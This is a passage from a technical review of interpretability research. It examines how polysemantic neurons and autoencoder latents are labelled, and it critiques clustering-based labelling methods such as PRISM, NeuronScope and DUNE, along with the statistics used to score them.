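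Suppose a monosemantic latent activates equally strongly on every "blue" and has the perfect label, "the word blue". If the high and medium excerpts both contain "blue" and the low one doesn't, the scorer can put the low one last but has to guess the order of the other two, so it gets 50%, which is below the average for the dominant latents. A latent with two senses could score higher if one sense activates it more strongly and the label names that sense first.

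The label may also be poor. A small model wrote it in one short sentence from top examples alone, so it could easily miss a sense or misdescribe the only one. Zhang and Wang tested this on six autoencoders by using a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as explainer, scorer or both. The dominant latents still scored lower on average in every combination, but the gap ranged from 3 to 19 points. The direction of the gap therefore seems fairly reliable for these autoencoders, but its size depends heavily on which models write and score the labels.

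As the limit on label length rose from 15 words to 30 and then 60, the overall score on 28 autoencoders rose from 57% to 60%, but the gap stayed between 4 and 5 points. If dominant latents scored lower because their extra senses didn't fit into 15 words, longer labels should have helped them more than the others. But the explainer still received only the strongest excerpts, so it may have had no evidence of those senses.

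### Known concepts, artificial data

To avoid labels altogether, Zhang and Wang trained 105 autoencoders on artificial activations that they had built from 128 known concepts. Each autoencoder had at least 256 latents, enough to give every concept its own. For each latent they found the best-matching single concept, the best "and" pair (both concepts present) and the best "or" pair (either present). They chose the match on half of the data and measured its correlation with the latent on the other half:

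| Latents | Single concept | "And" pair | "Or" pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant quarter | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| The rest | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

Latents resembled "A or B" more than "A" and far more than "A and B". This is the best evidence that latents can be polysemantic in the sense that causes trouble for labels, because a label for one concept in an "or" pair leaves out the other. The "or" pairs do have a small built-in advantage, since adding a very rare concept to a single concept hardly changes when the formula is true. The best "or" pair should therefore do about as well as the best single concept even for a monosemantic latent. But the advantage of 0.17 for the dominant latents is larger than this would explain.

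The table also shows that the dominant latents match a single concept better than the others do, although they are supposed to be less monosemantic. Zhang and Wang reply that correlation penalises a latent for covering only part of a concept, which is different from mixing concepts. They therefore used a second measure, which is 1 if a latent activates only when one particular concept is present and 0 if it activates regardless of that concept. Across 210 autoencoders, the dominant latents averaged between 0.08 and 0.09 on this measure, and the others between 0.10 and 0.11.

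The difference is in the predicted direction, but both numbers are very close to 0. By this measure, nearly all the artificial latents were badly mixed, and dominance hardly mattered. The measure counts any activation above zero, however faint, which may partly explain these results. Real text also has a different structure from the artificial data, so one can't use these figures to estimate what share of a language model's latents are mixed.

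### Finding the intruder

One can also test whether a latent's examples belong together without writing a label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) gave readers five short excerpts. Four activated a latent at similar strengths, and the readers had to pick out the fifth, the intruder, which did not activate it. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The latents came from four autoencoders for SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters.

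Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents and were right 65% of the time. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven, which they regard as uninterpretable. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored somewhat lower but did well on mostly the same latents, with a correlation of 0.84 between its scores and theirs.

A low score on this test can't be the fault of a bad label. But a high score doesn't show that a latent has only one sense. Suppose that a latent has two equally common senses and that an ideal reader recognises both. If the four activating excerpts split two and two, the intruder is the only one without a partner, and the reader finds it. If they split three and one, two excerpts have no partner, and the reader has to guess between them. On average, the reader is right 75% of the time. The same reasoning gives the following scores:

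| Senses of the latent | Score of an ideal reader |
|---|---|
| One | 100% |
| Two, with shares of 90% and 10% | 85% |
| Two, equally common | 75% |
| Three, equally common | 56% |

The human average of 65% is therefore equally compatible with many latents having two or three clear senses and with each latent having one sense that the readers didn't always recognise. A third of the latents scored above 80%, but even these could have a secondary sense with a 10% share.

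The four excerpts had similar activation strengths, so the test would also miss senses that activate a latent at different strengths. To catch these, a second version used five excerpts that all activated the latent, with one from a different tenth of the activation range. If a latent had one sense and was either on or off, the tenths would look alike and a reader would pick out the odd excerpt 20% of the time. With four excerpts from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51% of the time.

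Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents can't be both monosemantic and simply on or off. A latent could still have one sense that comes in degrees, such as how angry a text is. In that case, one strong excerpt among four weak ones should have been about as easy to spot as one weak excerpt among four strong ones, but Llama picked out the strong excerpt only 13% of the time, worse than guessing. This could be because the strong excerpts resemble one another while the weak ones vary, so that nothing stands out among them.

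### Why training can favour mixed latents

Mixed latents need not be a sign that training has failed. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, published in May 2026, Tommaso Mencattini and two colleagues analyse a simplified autoencoder with two costs. One is the number of latents that are active on an input, which they call the rate. The other is the reconstruction error, or distortion. If S is the set of concepts in an input and Ŝ is the set that the autoencoder reconstructs, the error is the number of concepts that are in one set but not the other:

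error = |S| + |Ŝ| − 2·|S ∩ Ŝ|

Suppose that an autoencoder has two latents for three concepts: salt, pepper and trains. Of 100 inputs, 50 contain both salt and pepper, 10 contain only salt, 10 only pepper and 30 only trains. (The numbers are invented.) These are the main options:

- **One latent for pepper and one for trains.** The autoencoder misses salt 60 times.
- **One latent for salt and one for pepper.** It misses trains 30 times.
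- **One latent for salt and pepper together, and one for trains.** It makes 20 errors, because it adds the missing seasoning whenever only one is present.

The mixed latent gives the smallest error. It also activates on either concept alone, so it behaves like an "or". A third latent would not necessarily help. If only one latent can be active at a time, three separate latents miss either salt or pepper on each of the 50 inputs that contain both, making 50 errors.

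Between the first and third options, the mixed latent is the better choice if salt is present in more than half of the inputs that contain pepper, and here it is present in 50 out of 60. Mencattini and colleagues prove more generally that requiring cleaner latents can never improve the other two measures and often worsens them. They think that getting cleaner latents without worsening those measures requires changing the training data, since no change of design can remove the trade-off.

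The exact formulas rest on the strong assumptions that concepts are either present or absent, that their directions are all at right angles, and that each latent is a plain sum of concepts. The rule also predicts that latents will mix concepts that often appear together. Such concepts are often related, and a label like "salt and pepper" describes them well. Korean text and HTTP requests hardly ever appear at the same token, so this account gives little reason to expect a latent that mixes them. It may better explain why latents are often broader than a single concept than why some are incoherent.

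Mencattini and colleagues also used the theory to check existing measures of interpretability. Under the theory, an autoencoder with both a lower rate and a lower error than another should, if anything, be more polysemantic. They compared pairs of TopK autoencoders for Gemma and found that the usual label-based score implied the opposite order in 89% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from a random score. They take this as evidence that label-based scores do not track polysemanticity. However, the theory describes the best possible autoencoders, and real ones may fall short in ways that reverse the order.

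### Senses that people have no word for

All these counts assume that a reader can tell when two inputs are unrelated. A reader who saw only the words "cradle", "autobus" and "fire escape" would have wrongly counted three senses for the vertical rails neuron. *polysemanticity is a misnomer*, an online essay, makes a similar point about neurons in language models that seem to respond to unrelated things but arguably represent one abstract idea. It suggests that a model builds specific concepts by combining such ideas. "Klezmer", for example, might combine traditional music, Jewishness and something like the sound of a clarinet. Nick Cammarata, who helped to describe the cat-and-car neuron in 2020, argued in 2026 that seemingly polysemantic neurons often detect a single coherent pattern.

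Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, looked for latents in Gemma 2 2B that correspond to the first letter of a word. The best candidate activated on roughly the words that begin with the letter in only 5% of cases. The candidate for "b" roughly tracks a "b" near the start of a word, so it also activated on "getBean" and "listBox". This pattern explains a good part of the latent's behaviour but far from all of it, since a simple rule for the latent that worked well on held-out words reached an F1 of only 0.55 over the whole vocabulary.

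It is hard to say how far this lowers the counts. Some of the 40 neurons that Mu and Andreas called polysemantic may have a common element that they missed. People can also see a common element where there is none, and the annotators in the BERT study sometimes found patterns in random sentences. A proposed common element therefore needs to be tested on new inputs. If the neuron detects vertical rails, it should activate on radiators and prison bars, which its formula doesn't mention, but it shouldn't if it has three separate senses.

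The objection is only partly reassuring for labelling, because an explainer that doesn't find the shared concept will name the most common examples or list several, as it would for a unit with several senses.

### Weak senses and the model's output

The extra senses may also have no effect on what the model does. Most of the increase from 31% to 85% comes from activations below the top range, which the rest of the model might not use. If so, a label that left out these senses would still describe everything the unit contributes.

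The evidence is against ignoring all weak activations. La Rosa and colleagues report that an image network uses several ranges of activation in its decisions. Paulo and Belrose found that readers could spot the intruder more often than chance even with the weakest tenth of a latent's activations, so weak activations are at least not pure noise.

Activation strength can also be misleading because weak activations are much more common than strong ones. A latent adds its direction to the layer in proportion to its activation. If the main sense activates a latent at 10 on 100 inputs and a secondary sense activates it at 2 on 900 inputs, the secondary sense contributes more in total (1,800 versus 1,000), even though it contributes only a fifth as much per input.

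Neither total measures influence, since later layers may amplify a small contribution or cancel a large one. Dominance doesn't measure influence either, although Zhang and Wang treat it as importance, because it is only a latent's share of activation. A direct test would set a unit to zero only on inputs that show a particular sense and measure how much the model's output changes. Running this test on each range would show how many of the 85% have a secondary sense that matters to the output. Explanations of the output could then safely leave out the secondary senses that don't matter to it, but labels used to search for units that respond to a topic would still need to include them, because the search will miss a unit if its label omits that topic.

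### The share that nobody has measured

No survey measures the share of published labels that omit a real sense. Mu and Andreas counted senses in image neurons, as did La Rosa and colleagues, but neither study compared them with published labels. Zhang and Wang scored labels they generated themselves, and Paulo and Belrose used no labels. Some labelling methods yield a rough measure of polysemanticity, such as the number of senses per neuron in *NeuronScope* or the similarity between a unit's descriptions in PRISM, but these measures depend on how finely the method divides the examples.

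The missing figure, the share of all labels that omit a sense, equals the share of labelled units that are polysemantic multiplied by the share of those units whose labels are incomplete. If half the labels for polysemantic units were incomplete, the two image counts would imply that 16% or 43% of all labels omit a sense. These estimates are too far apart to be much use, and they rely on counts of image neurons, while most published labels are for latents in language models. Measuring the share directly would require taking a random sample of published labels, searching beyond each unit's top examples for its senses, and checking whether the label covers each one.

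## Experiments that cluster examples before labelling

Clustering could remove the need to fit several senses into one label. A program first sorts a unit's activating examples into groups of similar ones, and the explainer then labels each group separately. If each group contains a single sense, it is reasonable to ask the explainer for "the common pattern". Sorting also makes it practical to use hundreds of examples instead of five or twenty, so a rare sense is less likely to be absent from the examples.

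This only works if the groups correspond to the unit's senses, which depends on how many groups the program forms and on what it treats as similar. (Clustering can also come later in the process, as in *NeuronScope*, which clusters the phrases of a draft label instead of the examples.)

### Grouping the images that activate a neuron

Clustering examples before labelling comes from work on image models. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) studied a late layer of the image classifier Inception V3. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most strongly and compared them by the activations of all 2,048 neurons in the layer. They merged the most similar images into groups, then merged the most similar groups, and stopped at a chosen distance, so the number of groups could differ between neurons. The average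 of each group's activations is its concept vector, a direction in the layer that matches the group better than the neuron does.

Clustering the top 100 images for neuron 35 produced a group of apples, a group of sports scenes and a group of three images with a net-like pattern. The team discarded groups of fewer than five images, including the nets. This rule removes flukes, but also any real meaning that appears in fewer than five of the top images. The team also removed outliers from the other groups, which left 52 images.

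The chosen distance also affects the number of groups. Neuron 1 activates on underwater images, and the method split these into scuba divers and general scenes such as coral. With a larger distance, the two groups merged. One group is better for labelling here, because "underwater scenes" covers both.

Eight people, three of them experts, then looked at images for concept vectors from the first eight neurons. They spotted the image from another concept every time and agreed with the suggested labels 97% of the time. The groups are evidently coherent, though these results don't show that they cover everything that activates the neurons.

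Comparing a neuron's top images by all the activations in a layer picks up differences unrelated to the neuron. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron for vegetation on the horizon. Some of its top images also contain boats or aeroplanes, which makes the images look dissimilar even though the neuron responds to neither. PURE instead compares images by how much each neuron in the layer below contributed to the neuron's activation. In three ResNet image classifiers, this produced more uniform groups, as measured by CLIP, than grouping by activations did.

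Dreyer and colleagues usually split each neuron's examples into two groups, which was too few for some neurons that seemed to have three senses. When they used more groups, the distance between groups often shrank, and they take this as a sign that most of the neurons are fairly monosemantic.

They also found a neuron that seems to respond to triangular shapes, including dog ears and the sails of toy windmills. CLIP puts the dogs and the windmills in separate groups, while PURE groups them together. PURE's grouping is probably better, because the neuron has one meaning, but it scores worse when CLIP is used to evaluate it.

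### How PRISM produces five labels

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, built clustering into a complete labelling method for language models. For each unit, PRISM works as follows:

1. It runs web pages through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens and averages the unit's activation over each excerpt. From the top 1% of excerpts, it takes 1,000, spaced evenly by rank.
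2. A separate language model converts each excerpt into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. K-means then sorts the excerpts into exactly k groups, with k = 5, so that each excerpt is close to the average of its group.
3. From each group, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the explainer, receives the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation, with the most strongly activating words in brackets. It writes a short description of what they have in common.

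If a sense accounts for 1% of a unit's examples, 20 random excerpts would include no example of it about 82% of the time, and 1,000 random excerpts would include none only about 0.004% of the time. But PRISM takes its 1,000 excerpts from the top 1%, so the larger sample doesn't help with senses that activate the unit weakly, and the explainer receives only 100 of those excerpts.

Averaging over a long excerpt also affects which examples PRISM finds. An excerpt with an activation of 50 on one token and 0 on the other 511 averages about 0.1. One with a constant activation of 0.2 averages higher, although most people would consider the single strong activation a better clue. This probably matters more for latents than for neurons, since latents are usually inactive.

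The paper's main example is neuron 3815 in the last layer of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as "possibly monosemantic". PRISM gave it labels including "Quantities, specifically numbers, and time periods", "Personal experiences or opinions" and "Indefinite articles before contextual nouns". Kopf and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to several distinct concepts.

That may be right, but different labels can describe different aspects of the same input. "I spent a few weeks there" contains a quantity, a period of time and an indefinite article, and reports a personal experience. If the neuron activates mainly on phrases like this, all three labels are partial descriptions of one sense. One could check by testing the neuron on impersonal sentences with quantities and on personal anecdotes without quantities.

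### The best of five labels against a single label

To score a label, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten texts that fit it and compared them with 1,000 random texts. The score is the inverse AUC described earlier (the paper calls it AUC), based on each text's average activation, so a worthless label should get about 0.5.

They tested 60 units from each of four models, except for GPT-2 Small, where they tested 59. For GPT-2 XL, they compared PRISM's labels with OpenAI's from 2023. For the other models, they used published labels from a method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which also considers how a unit affects the model's output. These are the average AUCs:

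| Units | Best of PRISM's five labels | Average of the five | Single label from another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

On GPT-2 XL, some of the increase from 0.64 to 0.85 may come from PRISM getting five attempts while the other method gets one, rather than from clustering. The paper includes two controls that show how much this matters. In one, the team gave each neuron five labels that PRISM had written for other units in the same model. In the other, Gemini labelled groups of random, unrelated sentences.

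| Labels for GPT-2 XL neurons | Best of five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM's own labels | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Labels written from random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Labels belonging to other units | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The best of five labels for the wrong neurons scores 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's label for the right neuron. Kopf and colleagues describe the control scores as almost random, which is true of the averages but not of the maximums.

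Sampling error would produce most of this effect. Suppose that a label is worthless, so that the ten texts written from it activate the neuron no differently from the m = 1,000 random ones. With n = 10, the standard deviation of the AUC is

√((n + m + 1) / (12·n·m)) = √(1,011 / 120,000) ≈ 0.09

The highest of five independent scores is, on average, about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The best of five worthless labels would therefore score about 0.61.

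The best of PRISM's own labels still scores 0.20 higher than the best of the reassigned ones, and the confidence intervals don't overlap (0.78 to 0.91 against 0.56 to 0.74). So PRISM often produces at least one label that accurately describes something about a GPT-2 XL neuron. This doesn't show that PRISM does better than OpenAI's older method. An average PRISM label scores 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's 0.64. A fair comparison of best labels would give OpenAI's method five attempts too. It would also choose each method's best label using one set of texts and score it on another, to remove the advantage of picking labels that scored well by luck.

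Averaging should be fair to PRISM even though its labels are meant to work as a set. As explained earlier, these scores barely penalise a label for omitting other senses, so an accurate label for a secondary sense should score well as long as that sense clearly activates the neuron. If all five labels described real senses, their average should be close to the maximum. An average of 0.65 would result if two labels scored 0.85 and the other three scored 0.52, which is what labels for the wrong neuron score.

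The team repeated the test with excerpts from other parts of the activation range. Excerpts from the top quarter gave the same AUCs as those from the top 1%. With excerpts from the bottom quarter, the average fell to 0.53 and the maximum to 0.69, close to the controls. PRISM therefore doesn't seem to recover senses that activate a neuron only weakly.

### Why the advantage disappears on latents

For latents, the best of PRISM's five labels scores no higher than the other method's single label, even though PRISM had the advantage of choosing its best label after scoring. The scores are equal on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2, the single label scores 0.58 and PRISM's best label scores 0.54, but the confidence intervals overlap a lot, so the single label may not be better.

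The team's other measure, the mean activation difference, gave mixed results. PRISM's best label scored higher on GPT-2 Small (6.0 against 2.1) and lower on Gemma 2 (5.3 against 12.2). The standard deviations were several times larger than most of these averages.

If most latents have only one meaning, clustering would find little. Kopf and colleagues suggest instead that latents may be harder to interpret than neurons. The test may also work badly on latents, since even the single labels score close to 0.5.

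PRISM's average AUC of 0.43 on Gemma 2 is below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The paper's formula for AUC may explain this, because it counts a comparison only if the text written from the label has a strictly higher activation, with no credit for ties. Latents are inactive on many texts, so there could be many ties at zero. For example, if a latent is inactive on 60% of the texts in each set, 36% of comparisons are ties, and a worthless label gets half of the remaining 64%, or 0.32. If the team computed the scores this way, 0.43 could be better than chance. The paper reports the control with reassigned labels only for GPT-2 XL, so it doesn't give a baseline for latents.

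### The number of groups

PRISM can't be used to count a unit's senses, because it gives every unit five labels. A unit with one sense gets five versions of the same label, and a unit with eight senses still gets only five labels.

A small human check illustrates the first problem. One of the paper's co-authors labelled PRISM's groups for six units without seeing Gemini's labels. For one unit, both the co-author and Gemini described almost all five groups in terms of units or measurements of time. For another, the groups were much more varied. Both mentioned special occasions and US presidents, but the co-author wrote about separation and encryption where Gemini wrote about recollection and personal experiences.

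The co-author also rated how polysemantic each unit seemed. Kopf and colleagues report that these ratings correlated highly with an automatic measure, but one team member's ratings of six units are not enough to validate that measure.

The automatic measure is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a unit's five labels. Low similarity suggests that the unit has several meanings. The paper calls this measure a polysemanticity score, although a higher score means less polysemanticity. Gemma 2 latents had the most similar labels in every layer tested. Labels for Llama neurons were hardly more similar to each other than labels picked at random.

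The Llama labels had an average AUC of only 0.52, so many of them may be wrong, and five wrong labels will also differ from one another. The similarity of a unit's labels helps show how many senses it has only if the labels are accurate, so these results are not good evidence that Llama neurons have an unusually large number of senses.

K-means also tends to leave rare senses mixed in with common ones. It tries to minimise the total squared distance between the excerpts and the centres of their groups. Separating a group into parts of n₁ and n₂ excerpts, with a distance D between their centres, reduces this total by

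n₁·n₂·D² / (n₁ + n₂)

Suppose that a group contains 400 excerpts with the main sense and 10 with a secondary sense, and that the centres of the two senses are a distance D apart. Giving the secondary sense its own group reduces the total squared distance by about 9.8·D². Splitting the main sense into two topics of 200 excerpts each, with centres a distance d apart, reduces it by 100·d². The second split gives the larger reduction whenever d is more than about 0.31·D, so k-means will separate the topics first if they are even a third as far apart as the two senses. The ten excerpts then stay in a much larger group, where they may not be among the 20 that the explainer receives.

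Raising k would help with rare senses but produce more duplicate labels for everything else. Kopf and colleagues leave this choice to future work, partly because their experiments need a lot of computing time. PRISM takes about nine minutes per unit on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. Labelling all 307,200 GPT-2 XL neurons on one card would take more than five years.

### Grouping by topic or by what the neuron picks up

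PRISM's sentence embeddings represent what an excerpt of up to 512 tokens is about, regardless of which unit is being studied, but the unit may be responding to a few words in the excerpt. PRISM will probably group two excerpts about cooking together even if a number activates the neuron in one and a person's name activates it in the other.

Some of PRISM's labels suggest that this happens. One is "Products or services with descriptions and/or characteristics", which would fit much of the web. Another GPT-2 XL label lists the health benefits of avocado, teriyaki chicken wings, parasites in reptiles and fertility supplements, among other things. Clustering should prevent umbrella labels and incoherent disjunctive labels like these, but each of them describes a single group of examples.

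Clustering by meaning can also separate examples that belong under one label. A neuron that tracks the spelling "bank" needs only one label, but a sentence embedding will put sentences about loans and sentences about rivers in different clusters. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* tested neurons on words with several meanings. For neurons that standard scores had flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of pairs of activating inputs shared a word form and did not involve genuinely different concepts. The researchers chose these inputs for their ambiguous words, so the share would be lower in ordinary text.

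A better approach may be to group examples by the part of the input that the neuron uses. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, does this with the neuron's own weights. If h is the list of numbers that the neuron receives at a token and w is the list of its weights, the neuron embedding is

e = (h₁·w₁, h₂·w₂, h₃·w₃, …)

The neuron's activation depends only on the sum of these products. An input with a weight of zero has no effect on the neuron and contributes nothing to e.

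For example, suppose a neuron has weights (1, 1, 0) and receives (2, 0, 5) from one text and (0, 2, 5) from another. The third number represents a topic both texts share. The cosine similarity of the raw inputs is 25/29, or 0.86, so ordinary clustering would probably group the two texts together. Their neuron embeddings are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), with a similarity of 0, because the neuron responds to a different thing in each text.

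Foote applied this to GPT-2 Small. For each neuron, he collected up to 100 examples that reached at least 75% of its maximum activation, taking the first that qualified rather than the strongest to get more variety. Like O'Mahony's team, he then merged similar examples until the groups were too far apart to combine, so the number of groups could vary. One neuron had six groups, two of which concerned numbers of events.

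Another neuron had a secondary sense outnumbered almost 50 to 1. A random draw of 20 examples would miss a sense that rare about two thirds of the time. K-means with five groups would probably absorb it into a larger group, and O'Mahony's rule of at least five images per group would delete it. Foote's method can keep it as a separate group, though with so few examples it's hard to be sure that a group is a real sense.

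Over all neurons, using the weights made the groups tighter and further apart:

| Median distance | Raw inputs | Neuron embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Within groups | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Between groups | 0.63 | 0.73 |

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because each column measures distance in its own representation. Multiplying by the weights could make groups look more distinct without making them more accurate. Foote found fewer errors by eye, but he didn't write or score any labels, so his results don't show that better groups lead to better labels.

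The method's groups also depend on which coordinates the model uses for its intermediate results. This is a weakness in language models, where these coordinates often have no special meaning. Rotating the first two coordinates in the example above by 45 degrees changes the weights to (√2, 0, 0) and the inputs to (√2, −√2, 5) and (√2, √2, 5). The neuron behaves as before, computing a sum of 2 for each text, but both neuron embeddings are now (2, 0, 0), so their similarity has gone from 0 to 1. This dependence is less of a problem for PURE because its coordinates are the activations of individual neurons in the layer below.

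*Circuit Insights* groups examples by which earlier latents and tokens contributed to the activation. Its method, CircuitLens, works on the latents of transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but approximate the computation of a whole layer. The number of groups isn't fixed in advance. In Gemma 2 2B, the method found an average of 1.05 groups per latent in the first layer tested, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21.

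These averages are not counts of senses either. One latent activated on colour words, mostly describing clothing, and CircuitLens separated white clothes from green or black boxes and bags. It treated white flowers and a grey mouse as outliers. A slightly looser setting gave a better result by putting all the examples into one group.

CircuitLens directly compares its method with one that doesn't cluster, using the same text and the same preference for strong activations. Clarity, which measures whether texts written from a label activate the latent, averaged 0.62 over ten layers for CircuitLens and 0.43 for the other method. Purity, which is closer to recall and so more relevant to missing senses, was 0.64 compared with 0.62. The CircuitLens labels were much better at describing something that activates the latent but hardly better at covering everything that does.

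These results may not be due to clustering alone. CircuitLens also hides irrelevant words from the explainer, which could account for much of the gain in clarity. After labelling each group, it merges the labels into one sentence of fewer than 30 words, and senses can get lost again in that step.

### Checking each group's label

Because groups can be wrong, it makes sense to test their labels before publishing them. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this for image models. They skip neurons that don't respond much more strongly to some images than to others. For each remaining neuron, they take the top 20 images, crop them to the region that activates the neuron most, and cluster the crops. They then use CLIP to choose the two phrases from a fixed list that best match each group.

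The number of groups is chosen using the silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated the groups are. This avoids fixing the number in advance, but the score isn't defined for a single group. Unless the method makes an exception, even a monosemantic neuron's examples will be split into at least two groups.

An image generator then draws pictures of each phrase. The phrase's activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do. For one neuron, the rate was 0.98 for "Curly Dense Coat" and 0.26 for "Small Round Beards".

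On ResNet-50, the final labels had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that doesn't cluster. However, Ji and colleagues discard every label with a below-average rate before they compute the final average. If five labels have rates of 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 40%, their average is 73%, and discarding the two below it raises the average to 88% without improving any label.

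The paper's tests with parts of the method removed give a better idea of what each part contributes:

| Version of the method | Average activation rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 86% |
| Without clustering | 82% |
| Without skipping neurons | 78% |
| Without discarding labels | 73% |
| Without any of the three | 46% |

The version that keeps all its labels still beats CLIP-Dissect by 15 percentage points, although some of this lead may come from skipping difficult neurons. Clustering adds about five points to the complete method.

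Discarding weak labels helps when they are wrong, but it can also remove real secondary senses. By definition, only about 1% of ordinary images pass the activation threshold. If 26% of the pictures of small round beards pass it, something in those pictures is probably relevant to the neuron, even if the label is inaccurate. Because the activation rate doesn't penalise omissions, discarding a correct label for a weaker sense improves the published score.

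The pictures also have to resemble the network's training data. For a network trained on satellite photographs, the average rate fell to 75%, because the generator produces ordinary views rather than aerial ones.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) makes a more thorough test possible by splitting the neuron itself. Much as PURE does, it groups image regions by the contributions of the layer below. The grouping algorithm infers the number of groups and leaves out ambiguous cases. *DUNE* then divides the neuron's incoming weights among subunits, one for each group. The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so their activations add up exactly to the neuron's activation before its fixed function is applied.

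PRISM's groups contain only strongly activating examples, whereas a DUNE subunit has an activation on every image, so one can test its label across the whole range of activations. The team chose the single best concept for each unit in DINOv2, an image model, and used it to predict the unit's activation on new images. The average correlation was 0.10 for the original neurons and 0.34 for the subunits. Missing a sense lowers a label's correlation over ordinary images, so this is better evidence than PRISM's that separating senses makes short labels more adequate.

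A correlation of 0.34 leaves most of a subunit's activity unexplained. The average also gives subunits for minor senses the same weight as those for the main sense, and a neuron with one sense may have several subunits with nearly the same label. Because the subunits add up to the neuron, one could add up the predictions from their labels and compare the total with the neuron's real activation. This would test how well the labels together explain the neuron, which an average over separate subunits doesn't measure.

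## Experiments that split draft labels and score each sense

A program can split a long draft label that mentions several senses, rather than sort the examples before labelling. It then groups the pieces and tests a label for each group. Some systems also write new inputs to test which of several rival labels is right. Both methods may produce a list of labels, which is harder to score fairly than a single label.

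### From one long draft to several labels

*NeuronScope*, from January 2026, describes a method for neurons in language models that works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly, from web pages and chatbot conversations, and drafts explanations that keep every plausible cue.
2. GPT-4o splits the drafts into single conditions that a test could prove wrong. Each is a full sentence beginning "This neuron activates when" or similar, and the instructions forbid any change of meaning.
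3. An embedding model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN groups similar sentences. It chooses the number of groups itself, but each group needs at least two sentences. The sentence closest to a group's centre becomes that group's label.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each label over as many as five rounds. In each round it receives the earlier versions with their scores and writes eight new candidates, and the program keeps the best. The score, as in OpenAI's pipeline, is the correlation between simulated and real activations.

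Unlike PRISM, which groups whole excerpts, *NeuronScope* groups statements about what activates the neuron, so irrelevant topics shouldn't affect the groups. But only the first step uses the excerpts. If the draft omits a sense, splitting and clustering can't recover it, and the rewriter, which receives only labels and scores, has no evidence of it.

The later steps can also lose senses that the draft contained. The paper follows one Llama 3.1 8B neuron through the process. The neuron's three draft labels mention words like "calculate" and "compute", the beginnings of lines of code or comments, and faulty or incomplete code. Two of the split sentences are about calculation, but none of the six final labels is. The final labels cover isolated symbols such as "#", the plus sign that marks added lines in a record of code changes, the "#" that opens a comment, faulty code, unfinished code, and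 the first character of a comment line. Calculation must have dropped out during clustering, either because HDBSCAN treated the two sentences as noise or because they joined a group whose central sentence was about something else.

The six labels also overlap. At least two concern the start of a comment, and faulty code and unfinished code are similar, so this neuron probably doesn't have six unrelated senses.

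### Five senses in one model, two in others

The team applied the method to four layers in each of three models. These are the ranges over the four layers:

| Model | Labels per neuron | Score without rewriting | Score with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

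These averages cover only the 200 neurons in each layer that activate most often, which may well have more senses than typical neurons. The clustering algorithm could also inflate the counts. By default, HDBSCAN returns either no groups or at least two. If the team kept that setting, a neuron with one sense could easily be counted as having two, and an average of 2.2 would be near the bottom of the possible range.

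Rewriting raised the score by about 0.05 in Llama and by 0.06 to 0.10 in the other two models. The table compares *NeuronScope* only with a version of itself that skips the rewriting step, so it doesn't show whether several labels predict a neuron's activations better than one.

Some of the gain may be due to chance, because the rewriting loop chooses among 40 candidates per label (five rounds of eight) using scores on the only held-out set the paper describes. The best of 40 equally good candidates would score about 2.2 standard deviations above their average, so a random error of 0.02 to 0.05 in each score would produce the whole improvement. Scoring the chosen labels on fresh text would show how much of the gain is real.

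The formal definition of the score also conflicts with the paper's goal, which is to find the best label for each sense, scored on the texts that show that sense. The definition uses one held-out set for the whole neuron. Of the earlier unit's 1,000 activating contexts, 700 came from sense A, 200 from B and 100 from C. A perfect label for C has a correlation of only 0.32 with the unit as a whole, while the label "A" has 0.84. A rewriter that turned "C" into "A" would therefore greatly improve the score but lose a sense. The number of labels would not show the loss, because the team counts the groups before rewriting. The rewritten labels in the Llama example stayed on their subjects, so the problem may be rare, but the rewriter's prompt doesn't require it to keep to the original sense.

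The only comparison with another method is in an appendix, which lists labels for five Llama neurons beside those from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, an earlier single-label method, but gives no scores. For one neuron, the earlier method's label was American towns such as Corvallis, Pullman and Stillwater, often with a university nearby. *NeuronScope* produced three labels: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any populated place in the world. These describe the same idea at three levels of generality, and "American university towns" might be better than any of them. For another neuron, one of the new labels is about combining "rabadon and void staff", two video game items, which looks like a detail from a single excerpt.

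### Agents that write their own tests

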